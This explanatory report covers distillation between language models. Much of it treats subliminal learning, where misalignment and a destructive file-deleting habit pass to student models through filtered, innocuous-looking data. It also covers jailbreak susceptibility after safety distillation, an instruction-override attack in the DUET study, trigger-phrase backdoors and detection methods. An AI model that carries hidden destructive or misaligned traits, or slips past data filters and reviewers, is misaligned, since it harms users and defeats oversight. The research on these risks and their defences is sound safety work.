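In the basic experiment, a model receives an instruction to love owls and then continues lists of random numbers. Software discards any answer that contains anything except correctly formatted numbers. The student, a fresh copy of the same model without the instruction, trains on the remaining answers and then answers questions such as "What is your favorite animal?" A control student trains on numbers from a copy that never had the instruction, to check whether training on numbers alone changes a model's favorite animal.

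According to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), GPT-4.1 students named the teacher's favorite animal or tree more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% for the control. The effect also appeared when the teacher wrote code. Another experiment used a misaligned teacher, one that tended to behave harmfully in ways its developers didn't intend. Its student still produced harmful outputs even after the researchers removed numbers with negative associations from the training data. Misalignment also passed to students through written solutions to mathematics problems.

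The effect has also appeared in open models, but unevenly. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026) reports a replication in which each student trained on 10,000 lists of numbers. After training on numbers from a teacher that loved Donald Trump, a Qwen model with 7 billion weights named him as its favorite politician in about 78% of answers, compared with 0.06% for the control. But students of teachers that loved dogs, elephants or tigers named those animals less often than the control did. The effect was smaller in a Gemma model and almost absent in a Ministral model. Chess moves transmitted preferences less well than numbers.

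Van der Weijden and colleagues found that the teacher's preference for pandas was barely detectable in its lists of numbers. A simple classifier trained to tell these lists from the control's scored 0.53, where 0.5 is chance.

### Why unrelated data can carry a trait

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem about a student that takes one small step of training. The supplement to Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, sets out its core. The teacher and the student start with the same weights, and some training then changes the teacher's weights by a small amount Δ. Let J be a table of how much each output on the number prompts changes when each weight changes. Then

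teacher's outputs − student's outputs ≈ JΔ

The student's first training step changes its weights in the direction that shrinks this difference fastest:

student's step = η × JᵀJΔ

where η is the size of the step. To check whether the student has moved the same way as the teacher, multiply the two changes weight by weight and add up the products:

Δ · (student's step) = η × |JΔ|²

A square can't be negative, so the student's step never points away from the teacher's change, whatever text the student trains on. If Δ was a small step towards liking owls, the student also comes to like owls slightly more, unless JΔ is zero, which means the change did not affect the teacher's numbers.

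A teacher and a student start as copies of a toy model with two weights, a and b, both set to 0. The model's preference score for owls is 2a + b, and its output on a number prompt is a − b. A training step that raises the teacher's owl score moves it to a = 0.2 and b = 0.1, so its number output rises to 0.1. Training the student to match that output moves it to a = 0.05 and b = −0.05. The student's owl score is now 2 × 0.05 − 0.05 = 0.05, although nothing in its training concerned owls.

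If a different base model trains on the same numbers, and its liking for owls is a + 2b, the same update changes that liking by 0.05 − 0.10 = −0.05, so this student likes owls less. Weights have different effects in different models, so an update that copies the teacher's numbers won't necessarily copy its preferences. This is probably why the effect mostly disappears when the teacher and student have different origins. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) makes a similar argument, and adds that shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing the text also destroys the signal.

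The theorem does not cover all the conditions in the experiments. It applies to a teacher whose weights have changed, but the teacher in the owl experiment only had an extra instruction in its context. Its guarantee also holds only for the first training step, and real training takes thousands.

Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, tracked subliminal learning over a whole training run in a small network for reading handwritten digits. The network had ten outputs for the digits and three spare ones. The teacher learned to read digits, while the student, which started from the same weights, learned only to match the teacher's spare outputs on images of random noise. The student still picked up some of the teacher's skill, averaging 55.3% accuracy on real digits over 100 runs, compared with about 10% for guessing.

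At 78% of the training steps, the student's update pointed slightly towards better digit reading. When Kitkana and Arora removed that part of each update, the student matched the spare outputs just as well but scored only 10.1% on digits. This small but consistent part of the updates was therefore enough to teach the student to read digits. Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) report in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* that the same kind of transfer requires shared starting weights.

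### How robust the effect is

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) raises the most serious doubt about subliminal learning in language models. Most experiments with open models train only a LoRA adapter, which limits the number of directions in which each layer can change. A Qwen model named wolves in 8.9% of its answers before training, 50.4% after training with 32 directions, and 22.0% after training with 256. The effect disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights.

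How often the student named wolves also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction at the start of a conversation. The student that named wolves 50.4% of the time was trained with Qwen's usual system prompt. With no system prompt, it named them only 12.9% of the time. A developer who tests a student under one prompt could easily miss a trait that appears under another.

Nief and colleagues call subliminal learning an artifact of adapters, which seems right for the preferences they tested. But this explanation can't hold for every network, because subliminal learning also occurred in digit classifiers whose weights were all trained. OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so outsiders can't tell whether the GPT-4.1 results depended on an adapter.

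Other studies have shown that more kinds of material can carry a trait. In *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026) passed on animal preferences through lists of names, minerals and musical instruments, answers to commonsense questions, and summaries of news stories. With the summaries, a preference for whales passed on almost every time, but a preference for giraffes never did.

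A teacher may not have to write the training text to pass on a trait. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a model that passed traits to students through the scores it gave as a judge, though only some traits and only to some students. It also cites evidence that a misaligned teacher can pass on its misalignment through on-policy distillation. The teacher and student also don't always have to be related models. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) cites recent work in which traits passed between different models when the training questions covered a broad range of subjects. This may be a different effect, because answers on many subjects leave more room for ordinary clues to a trait.

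### An agent that learned to delete

In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) came closer to real practice than the experiments with favorite animals and number lists, because they studied a harmful trait and used training data that could teach a useful skill. They trained a Llama model with 8 billion weights to delete files and accounts, then had it write 400 short plans for safe tasks such as producing a report. They discarded every plan that named a destructive tool or contained words such as "delete", "wipe" or "clean", and trained a fresh copy of Llama on the rest.

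They then gave the student 100 ambiguous tasks, such as dealing with a suspicious file, where it could either destroy something or choose a reversible action. In one version, the student only wrote a plan. In another, its tool calls ran in a simulated environment, and it could investigate before acting. The figures are percentages.

| Model | Plan starts with a destructive action | First action is destructive when tools run | Runs that destroyed something |
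|---|---|---|---|
| Llama before training | 1.2 | 3.2 | 6.4 |
| Student of a teacher trained on random harmless tasks | 16.4 | 5.1 | 5.4 |
| Student of a teacher trained to choose reversible actions | 6.9 | 4.9 | 11.2 |
| Student of the deleting teacher | 35.5 | 24.9 | 33.9 |

The two control students show that part of the result in the first column does not come from a teacher's habit of deleting. All the teachers wrote short plans in which they committed to one action, and a student that learns to commit quickly will sometimes choose the wrong action. When the tools were running, the controls' first actions were almost as safe as the untrained model's, but the deleting teacher's student was still 20 points worse than the cautious teacher's student. The size of the effect is uncertain because the first-column figure varied widely across three training runs (59.8%, 8.8% and 37.8%).

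The rate for a Qwen student of the same teacher rose from 16.2% to 25.5%. This is weak evidence of transfer between model families, because a harmless teacher had produced a larger increase, 15 points, in the Llama student.

The theorem may not fully explain the transfer. The filter removed between 39% and 84% of the deleting teacher's plans and almost none of the controls', so the remaining set of tasks could itself have carried information. Larger models inherited the trait even though the filter kept most of their data, which suggests that this selection isn't essential. Dang and colleagues could not identify what carried the trait.

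### Refusals after reasoning distillation

A teacher's safety behavior often doesn't pass to the student as readily. *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025) compares six models before and after reasoning distillation. After distillation, the models generally refused fewer risky questions and gave fewer responsible answers. But most gave a smaller share of harmful answers than before, while two Qwen models, with 14 and 32 billion weights, gave a larger one.

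A likely reason for such losses is that DeepSeek's training set, mostly mathematics and code, gave students little practice at refusing. The students were Qwen and Llama models, so the theorem does not imply that R1's caution would pass to them through unrelated text.

Adding the teacher's refusals to the training data, the obvious remedy, can make the student less safe. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) describes students that became easier to jailbreak, or trick into giving harmful answers, after training on a teacher's safe responses. When the researchers kept only simple refusals, the jailbreak success rate was about 7 points higher for a Gemma model, but about 2 points lower for a Qwen model and 7 points lower for a Llama model. All three got worse at school mathematics. *ThinkSafe* (2026) reports the same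 decline whenever the safety data came from a different model, although one student's safety improved by 25.3%.

The teacher's reasoning about a risky request may contribute to the problem, because a trace can identify a danger and then include harmful detail about it. According to *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models* (2025), removing every trace with a risky pattern would have left 6.6% of the data.

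Even a student that still refuses may do so shallowly. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) found that, on some prompts, the first sentence of reasoning determined whether DeepSeek's 8-billion-weight Llama student would refuse. In OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, the decision developed more gradually. The paper suggests that, through imitation, the student may have learned to write text that looks like deliberation but doesn't fully work as deliberation. A comparison of two models can't establish that, but the pattern is similar to that of the students that learned to write "wait" without learning to check their work.

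### Suppressed knowledge that stays behind

Developers sometimes don't want an ability to pass to the student. Unlearning, which trains a model to stop using certain knowledge, usually only suppresses that knowledge, and a little further training brings it back. Lee, Foote and colleagues tested whether a student of such a model would also have the suppressed ability (*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, 2025).

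Researchers trained one small model on English and Korean and suppressed its Korean. They trained another on arithmetic and suppressed its multiplication and division. In each case, a student network that started with random weights then learned to match the suppressed model's probabilities. The researchers gave the suppressed models and their students up to 500 steps of training on the missing material, at several learning rates, and used the result from the run that recovered the most ability. The students learned the material much more slowly than the suppressed models did, in some cases almost as slowly as a model that had never seen it.

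How quickly a student learned Korean depended on its starting weights. In another test, the teacher had never seen any Korean. One student started with random weights and the other with the bilingual model's weights, and both learned to match the teacher's outputs almost exactly. The second quickly relearned Korean, because matching the outputs hadn't erased the language from its weights.

This result is compatible with subliminal learning, in which a student picks up a trait that is absent from the text, because the owl student shares its starting weights with its teacher and the random network doesn't. The random network has to learn only what it needs to reproduce its teacher's outputs, which no longer includes Korean.

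To avoid training a whole model from nothing, Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the suppressed model and repairing it by distillation:

student's starting weights = (1 − α) × suppressed model's weights + α × β × random noise

β sets the strength of the noise. A larger α removes more of the old knowledge but makes the repair take longer. At its strongest, the method was as resistant as retraining without the unwanted data, using 60% to 80% of the computation.

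The evidence is weaker for realistic models. The method slowed the relearning of hazardous biology and cybersecurity knowledge in a Gemma model with 2 billion weights, but the model's score on a general knowledge test fell by 4.88% on average. The researchers suspect that they repaired the model with too little data.

*DUET* (2026) tests a milder attack, an instruction to ignore earlier instructions. A prompt made a teacher withhold what it knew about Harry Potter, and a student learned to behave the same way without the prompt. The attack raised the teacher's recall score from 4.5 to 37.6, close to its normal 40, but the student's only from 6.0 to 7.3. Retraining may still remove a trait that withstands such an instruction, as the bilingual student showed.

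### What a developer can inspect

A student can use a generated program or a skill file without any training. Its weights don't change, so the theorem gives no reason to expect a hidden trait to pass this way. A developer can also read GPT-4's function for the bookshelf puzzle, run it on puzzles with known answers, and cut off its network access. But the same code could carry a trait if someone later added it to a training set, as the code in Cloud and colleagues' experiment did.

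Readable material can also be wrong or harmful, and inspection can miss the problem. Tests cover only the cases that someone thought to try, and a reader can overlook a wrong unit or a malicious instruction in a skill file.

Reading traces and trajectories will catch an openly dangerous step, but not a trait that leaves no visible sign. Dang and colleagues had a second model check 1,200 filtered plans for any hint of destruction. It removed one plan, and the students were no safer afterwards. A teacher's probabilities or a judge's scores give a reader even less to inspect. Dang and colleagues recommend testing how both teacher and student behave in ambiguous situations, which works only if the tester thinks of the right situation.

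The method of Egan and colleagues can find a trait without a prior guess about what it is. One teacher produces datasets for several different tasks, and a separate copy of the student trains on each. To find a direction in which all the copies' weights moved by nearly the same amount, the researchers divide the average movement by its variance across the copies. Suppose three copies move by 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 in the direction of a trait and by 1, 2 and 6 in the direction of a skill. The average movement is larger for the skill (3, compared with 1 for the trait), but the ratio is much higher for the trait (150, compared with 0.6 for the skill).

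Subtracting the direction from the model's weights removed the animal preference and left performance on the tasks intact. Moving the weights far along it made the model mention the animal in answers to unrelated questions, so a developer can identify the trait. The experiments used one 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with small adapters and simple preferences. The calculation returns a direction even when there is no trait to find, so someone still has to examine the result.

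This method might miss a trait that appears only after a trigger phrase, because it assumes that the trait affects every dataset in much the same way. Behavioral tests would also miss the trait unless they included the phrase. Dang and colleagues trained a teacher to delete things only after a trigger phrase. Its students didn't inherit the behavior, but the teacher had learned it only weakly.

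## What access each channel needs and what it costs

Some owners of strong models publish the weights, so anyone with enough computing power can run and examine the models. Others sell access through an API, which lets a customer's software send text and get a reply. The owner decides whether that reply includes token probabilities, the model's reasoning, or only its final answer.

### Four levels of access

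| Access to the teacher | Channels it opens |
|---|---|
| Final answers only | Training on answers and short solutions, generated tools, skill files, plans and advice, grading of the student's attempts |
| Full reasoning | Training on reasoning traces |
| Token probabilities | Soft targets, and on-policy distillation if the service also scores text that the student wrote |
| Weights | All of these without the owner's help, and methods that copy or merge weights |

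Each level usually includes the ones above it in the table, though a service could return probabilities for an answer while hiding the reasoning behind it.

On-policy distillation requires the teacher to assign probabilities to tokens the student generated, so a service that returns probabilities only for its own model's text won't work. Alibaba, DeepSeek and the other developers that have applied the method on a large scale used their own models as teachers.

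Programs and instructions need the least access, because the teacher model gives them as its final answer. Cai and colleagues needed only the text of GPT-4's function and sample calls. An agent's actions are also hard to hide from a customer who runs the harness, since the harness has to receive each tool call to carry it out. MENTOR's reward uses only the teacher's tool calls and answer, so it could work with a teacher whose thoughts stay hidden.

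The developer also needs access to the student. Training requires the student's weights or a service that fine-tunes the student for the developer. A skill file works with any student that can read and follow it, including one the developer only rents.

### Text without probabilities

It can seem that text alone must be an inefficient teacher. Suppose a teacher starts a certain kind of problem by factoring 60% of the time and by using a formula 40% of the time. Its probabilities show this split at once. A student that sees only text has to estimate it from examples, and after n examples the typical error is

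√(0.6 × 0.4 / n)

It takes about 100 examples to bring that down to 5 percentage points, for a single choice in a single kind of problem.

Small models have learned a great deal from text alone. DeepSeek trained R1's students on 800,000 samples and, as the textbook chapter *Knowledge distillation* points out, used no temperature, KL divergence or teacher probabilities. A student that has to solve problems needs one method that works, not a record of how often its teacher uses each good method. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* suggests that "synthetic data" would be a better name for most of what people call distillation, since developers simply collect a stronger model's outputs and train on them.

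Text has to make up in quantity for what it lacks in detail. RLHF Book's *Lecture 7* gives approximate sizes for well-known training sets. Stanford Alpaca, from 2023, has 52,000 prompts and 10 million tokens, while OpenThoughts 3, a reasoning set from 2025, has 1.2 million prompts and 10 billion tokens. The average example is about 190 tokens long in the first set and about 8,300 in the second. At an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, generating a set the size of OpenThoughts 3 with a commercial teacher model would cost about $100,000.

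### When a one-off cost pays off

Let C be the strong model's cost per task, c the weak model's, and F the one-off cost of the transfer. Every task that goes to the weak model instead of the strong one saves C − c, so the transfer pays for itself after

number of tasks = F / (C − c)

Suppose the strong model costs 15 times as much as the weak one, and making a tool takes six strong-model calls, each as expensive as an ordinary task. Then F is 6 × 15c = 90c. Each task the weak model does instead of the strong one saves 14c, and 90c / 14c is about 6.4, so the tool recovers its cost by the seventh task. A higher price ratio hardly changes this, and at 100 to 1 it still takes seven tasks. At 2 to 1 it takes twelve.

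Toolmaking can also fail. GPT-4 produced a working function for the ordering puzzles in three of five attempts. If every attempt takes six calls, a working function takes ten calls on average, which moves the break-even point to 11 tasks.

The formula also assumes that the two models do equally good work. If software can recognize a wrong answer and the model can try again, it is better to compare the cost per solved task. This is C / P for a strong model that succeeds with probability P on each try, and c / p for a weak model that succeeds with probability p. GPT-4 solved 88.8% of the ordering puzzles by reasoning in words, and GPT-3.5 Turbo solved 79.7% with GPT-4's function. At a price ratio of 15, a solved puzzle costs 16.9c with the strong model and 1.25c with the weak one, so the savings cover the cost of a 90c tool after six solved puzzles.

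The tool saves much less when compared with the weak model on its own. GPT-3.5 Turbo solved 66.4% of the puzzles without the function, which comes to 1.51c per solved puzzle if a try costs the same either way. The tool then saves only about 0.25c per solved puzzle, so it must solve about 360 puzzles to earn back 90c. This break-even figure applies to a developer who could have managed with the weak model and a few retries.

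If nobody can detect the wrong answers, retries don't help and each mistake adds a cost. GPT-3.5 Turbo with the function saves 14c per puzzle but makes 9.1 more mistakes per 100 puzzles than GPT-4. It is therefore cheaper overall only if a mistake costs less than 14c / 0.091, or about 154c, which is roughly the price of ten GPT-4 answers. A wrong figure in a tax return could easily cost more.

Success rates matter more when the saving per task is smaller. In Sowietzki and colleagues' experiment with software repairs, the advised model cost 48.1% as much as the adviser working alone. But it fixed 48.0% of the problems, while the adviser fixed 62.0%, so each of its successful repairs cost about 62% as much as one of the adviser's.

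Sometimes the weak model is already good enough that further transfer has little gap to close. Together AI's *GLM-5.3 vs. GLM 5.3 Flash on DeepSWE*, a vendor's comparison based on 900 attempts at coding tasks, reports that the smaller model cost a seventeenth as much as the larger one. The smaller model's success rate was 5.6 percentage points lower with one try and 2.6 points lower when each model had four tries.

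### Measured costs of training and skill files

Training costs far more at the start than a tool does. For the Qwen3 model with 8 billion weights, Alibaba reported 1,800 GPU hours for on-policy distillation and 17,920 for reinforcement learning, which gave a worse result. (GPUs are the chips that most AI models run on.) At an assumed $2 per GPU hour, the two runs would cost $3,600 and $35,840. If a task costs 15 cents with a strong model and one cent with the student, distillation pays for itself after about 26,000 tasks and reinforcement learning after 256,000. These figures apply to a company that already has a good teacher, because they leave out the cost of training one. They also leave out the cost of the earlier training on teachers' text that both runs built on.

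Thinking Machines Lab compared on-policy distillation with further training on traces. It estimated from the trend in its own runs that its student would need about 2 million traces to score 70% on AIME 2024. On-policy distillation reached that score with about a ninth of the computation estimated for training on existing traces, or about a thirtieth if the teacher still had to generate them. The reduction could be smaller in practice, because the lab didn't do the run with 2 million traces, and Xie and colleagues found that better tuning often narrows the advantage of on-policy training.

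A skill file takes little work to write, but an agent has to process it on every task. If a file of 5,000 tokens stays in the context for 20 calls to the model, the agent processes 100,000 extra tokens, though many services charge less for text they have recently processed. A good file can save more tokens than it adds. Belikova and colleagues compared handcrafted skills with versions revised using agents' earlier runs, on a task of finding abnormal delays in a data stream. With the revised version, Claude used 326,000 fewer tokens (62%), and Hermes, another agent system, used 48,000 fewer (16%). These savings are relative to the handcrafted skill rather than to no skill at all, and revising the file also takes work.

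A developer pays some of these costs again when a new model replaces the teacher or the student:

| Channel | Paid once | Paid on every task | New teacher | New student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on traces | Writing and checking traces, training | Longer answers, if the student now thinks at length | New traces and training, if the developer wants its methods | New training, with the old traces |
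| On-policy distillation | Training, with the teacher scoring throughout | As above | New training, if the developer wants its methods | New training and scoring |
| Generated tool | Writing and testing | Reading the description and writing a call | Nothing | New tests |
| Skill file | Writing and testing | Reading the file | Nothing | New tests and often a revision |
| Plans and advice | Little or nothing | The teacher's fee | A different fee | New tests |

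Tools and skill files suit developers who change models often. Training suits developers who keep the same student model and have a very large number of similar tasks. Advice is the only channel here that needs the teacher on every task, so it alone stops working if the teacher's owner withdraws access.

### Copying without the owner's consent

Companies routinely use distillation on their own models. Google's Gemini Flash models, for example, learn from larger Gemini models (Toner, 2026, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*). The dispute concerns companies that train on a competitor's model in violation of the competitor's terms of service. OpenAI restricts the use of its models' output to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic forbids it without permission.

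In February 2026, both companies accused Chinese developers of breaking these terms. OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek was making "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on the abilities of American models, according to a memo described by the Taipei Times (2026). OpenAI also said it had found new methods meant to get around its defenses.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) alleged that three developers had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. According to Anthropic, MiniMax and Moonshot mostly sought examples of coding and tool use, while DeepSeek sought reasoning and also used Claude to grade answers for reinforcement learning. Anthropic also said that when it released a new model during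 MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. In June, Anthropic made a similar accusation against Alibaba.

In September, the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA published a joint advisory on Chinese AI companies. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* lists them as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies called distillation "the core, not merely a supplement" of how these companies build models, but said only that the Chinese government was "likely" aware. They also objected to the $5.6 million figure for training DeepSeek's model because it excludes the cost of data obtained from other companies' models, which is part of F in the break-even formula.

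China's foreign ministry called the accusations unfounded and credited the country's progress to self-reliance. It didn't answer any of the specific claims about the six companies, according to Stan (2026) in *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*. China's commerce ministry had earlier accused many American companies of distilling Chinese models, as CNA's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples* (2026) reports.

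AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), published in November, reports the findings of a Reuters review of more than 300 academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents from China. Reuters found that distillation of American models had spread from academic experiments into ordinary industrial use. In one paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had GPT-4o mini translate them, and trained a Qwen model with 72 billion weights on the resulting 10,750 examples in two languages. In another, researchers from the university and the delivery company Meituan had GPT-4o write plans for coordinating several agents on programming problems, then used the plans to help train a smaller model to do the coordinating.

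A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the attraction was getting repeated use out of one expensive query. The break-even formula is based on the same reasoning. In the documents, the government encourages distillation as a way to make AI cheaper for industry but doesn't tell companies to distill American models.

These documents are good evidence that the practice is common, since the researchers described it themselves, but weaker evidence of wrongdoing. Toner notes that people largely accept academic distillation as legitimate as long as it isn't used to build a commercial competitor. The law is also unsettled. Wright (2026) points out in *What Is AI Model Distillation?* that Anthropic accused Alibaba of using Claude "illicitly" rather than illegally. Breaking the terms of service is a breach of contract, and Toner adds that distillation might count as improperly acquiring a trade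 secret if it lets a developer recreate a competitor's training data.

### How much the copying helps

Nobody outside the companies can say how much the accused developers gained. Anthropic based its figures on its own records, which outsiders can't check. It also has a commercial interest in the matter and a political one, since it supports limits on chip exports to China. Even if its counts are exact, they measure how often the developers queried Claude, not how much of the output they trained on or how much their models improved. Measuring the improvement would require training the same model with and without the copied data.

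The number of exchanges is a poor guide to how much a developer gains from them. DeepSeek's alleged 150,000 exchanges are less than 1% of the total Anthropic reported, but almost nine times the 17,000 traces that raised a Qwen model's AIME score by 40 points. That model had never learned to reason at length, though, and a developer whose model already does would probably gain less from the same amount of text.

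A US official told Reuters that the US government considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work said it was one factor among several, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Toner finds strong evidence that Chinese companies distill American models and expects that they benefit somewhat, but she thinks distillation is unlikely to be the main reason they keep up. She also stresses that distillation, unlike stealing the weights, cannot copy a whole model.

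*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) argues that cutting Chinese developers off from American models would do them little harm. On this view, the large gains come from reinforcement learning, in which a model trains on its own attempts at problems whose answers software can check. A teacher's text helps the model get its first few successes, but the model could also get those by making many attempts and training on the correct ones, which would take some extra computation.

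This may be right for the largest models, since DeepSeek's R1 acquired its reasoning through reinforcement learning, but it fits smaller ones less well. DeepSeek got much worse results from applying reinforcement learning directly to a 32-billion-weight model than from training one on R1's traces. A teacher can also contribute to reinforcement learning. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek used Claude as a grader, and some campaigns of this kind aim to generate tens of thousands of problems for a model to practice on.

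Restricting access may also come too late, or leave other teachers available. A student keeps what it has already learned, so a block affects only later training. This is a reason to doubt the White House official Michael Kratsios' argument, reported in Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), that distilled models' abilities might not hold up as owners got better at detecting distillation. Lambert argues in *How distillation is used today* that strong open-weight models remove the need to use Claude or GPT as a teacher, and may be easier to distill from because developers can modify them. Open-weight models also offer the fullest access of any teacher, including the probabilities that on-policy distillation requires.

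### What owners do about it

An owner can hide a model's reasoning, show only a summary of it, or alter it to make it less useful for training. This probably hinders copying, since Li and colleagues' Qwen model improved greatly when trained on long reasoning traces but got slightly worse when trained on short solutions. But hiding the reasoning doesn't protect the tool calls, programs and instructions that customers pay for, and coding and tool use were the main targets in two of the three campaigns Anthropic described.

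Anthropic also looks for large numbers of similar requests from coordinated accounts, checks some kinds of customer more carefully, and shares what it finds with other developers, cloud companies and the authorities. It is working on changes that would make its models' output less useful to anyone trying to copy the models, without making it worse for other customers.

In their September advisory, the agencies go further and suggest that companies subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers without telling them, while informing legitimate researchers. The Next Web objects that wrongly suspected customers would get worse answers and have no way of knowing. In April, Toner had warned that many measures against distillation would probably also flag legitimate use. She recommends measures such as sharing information about threats and helping companies monitor their models, which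 also help against other kinds of misuse and theft.
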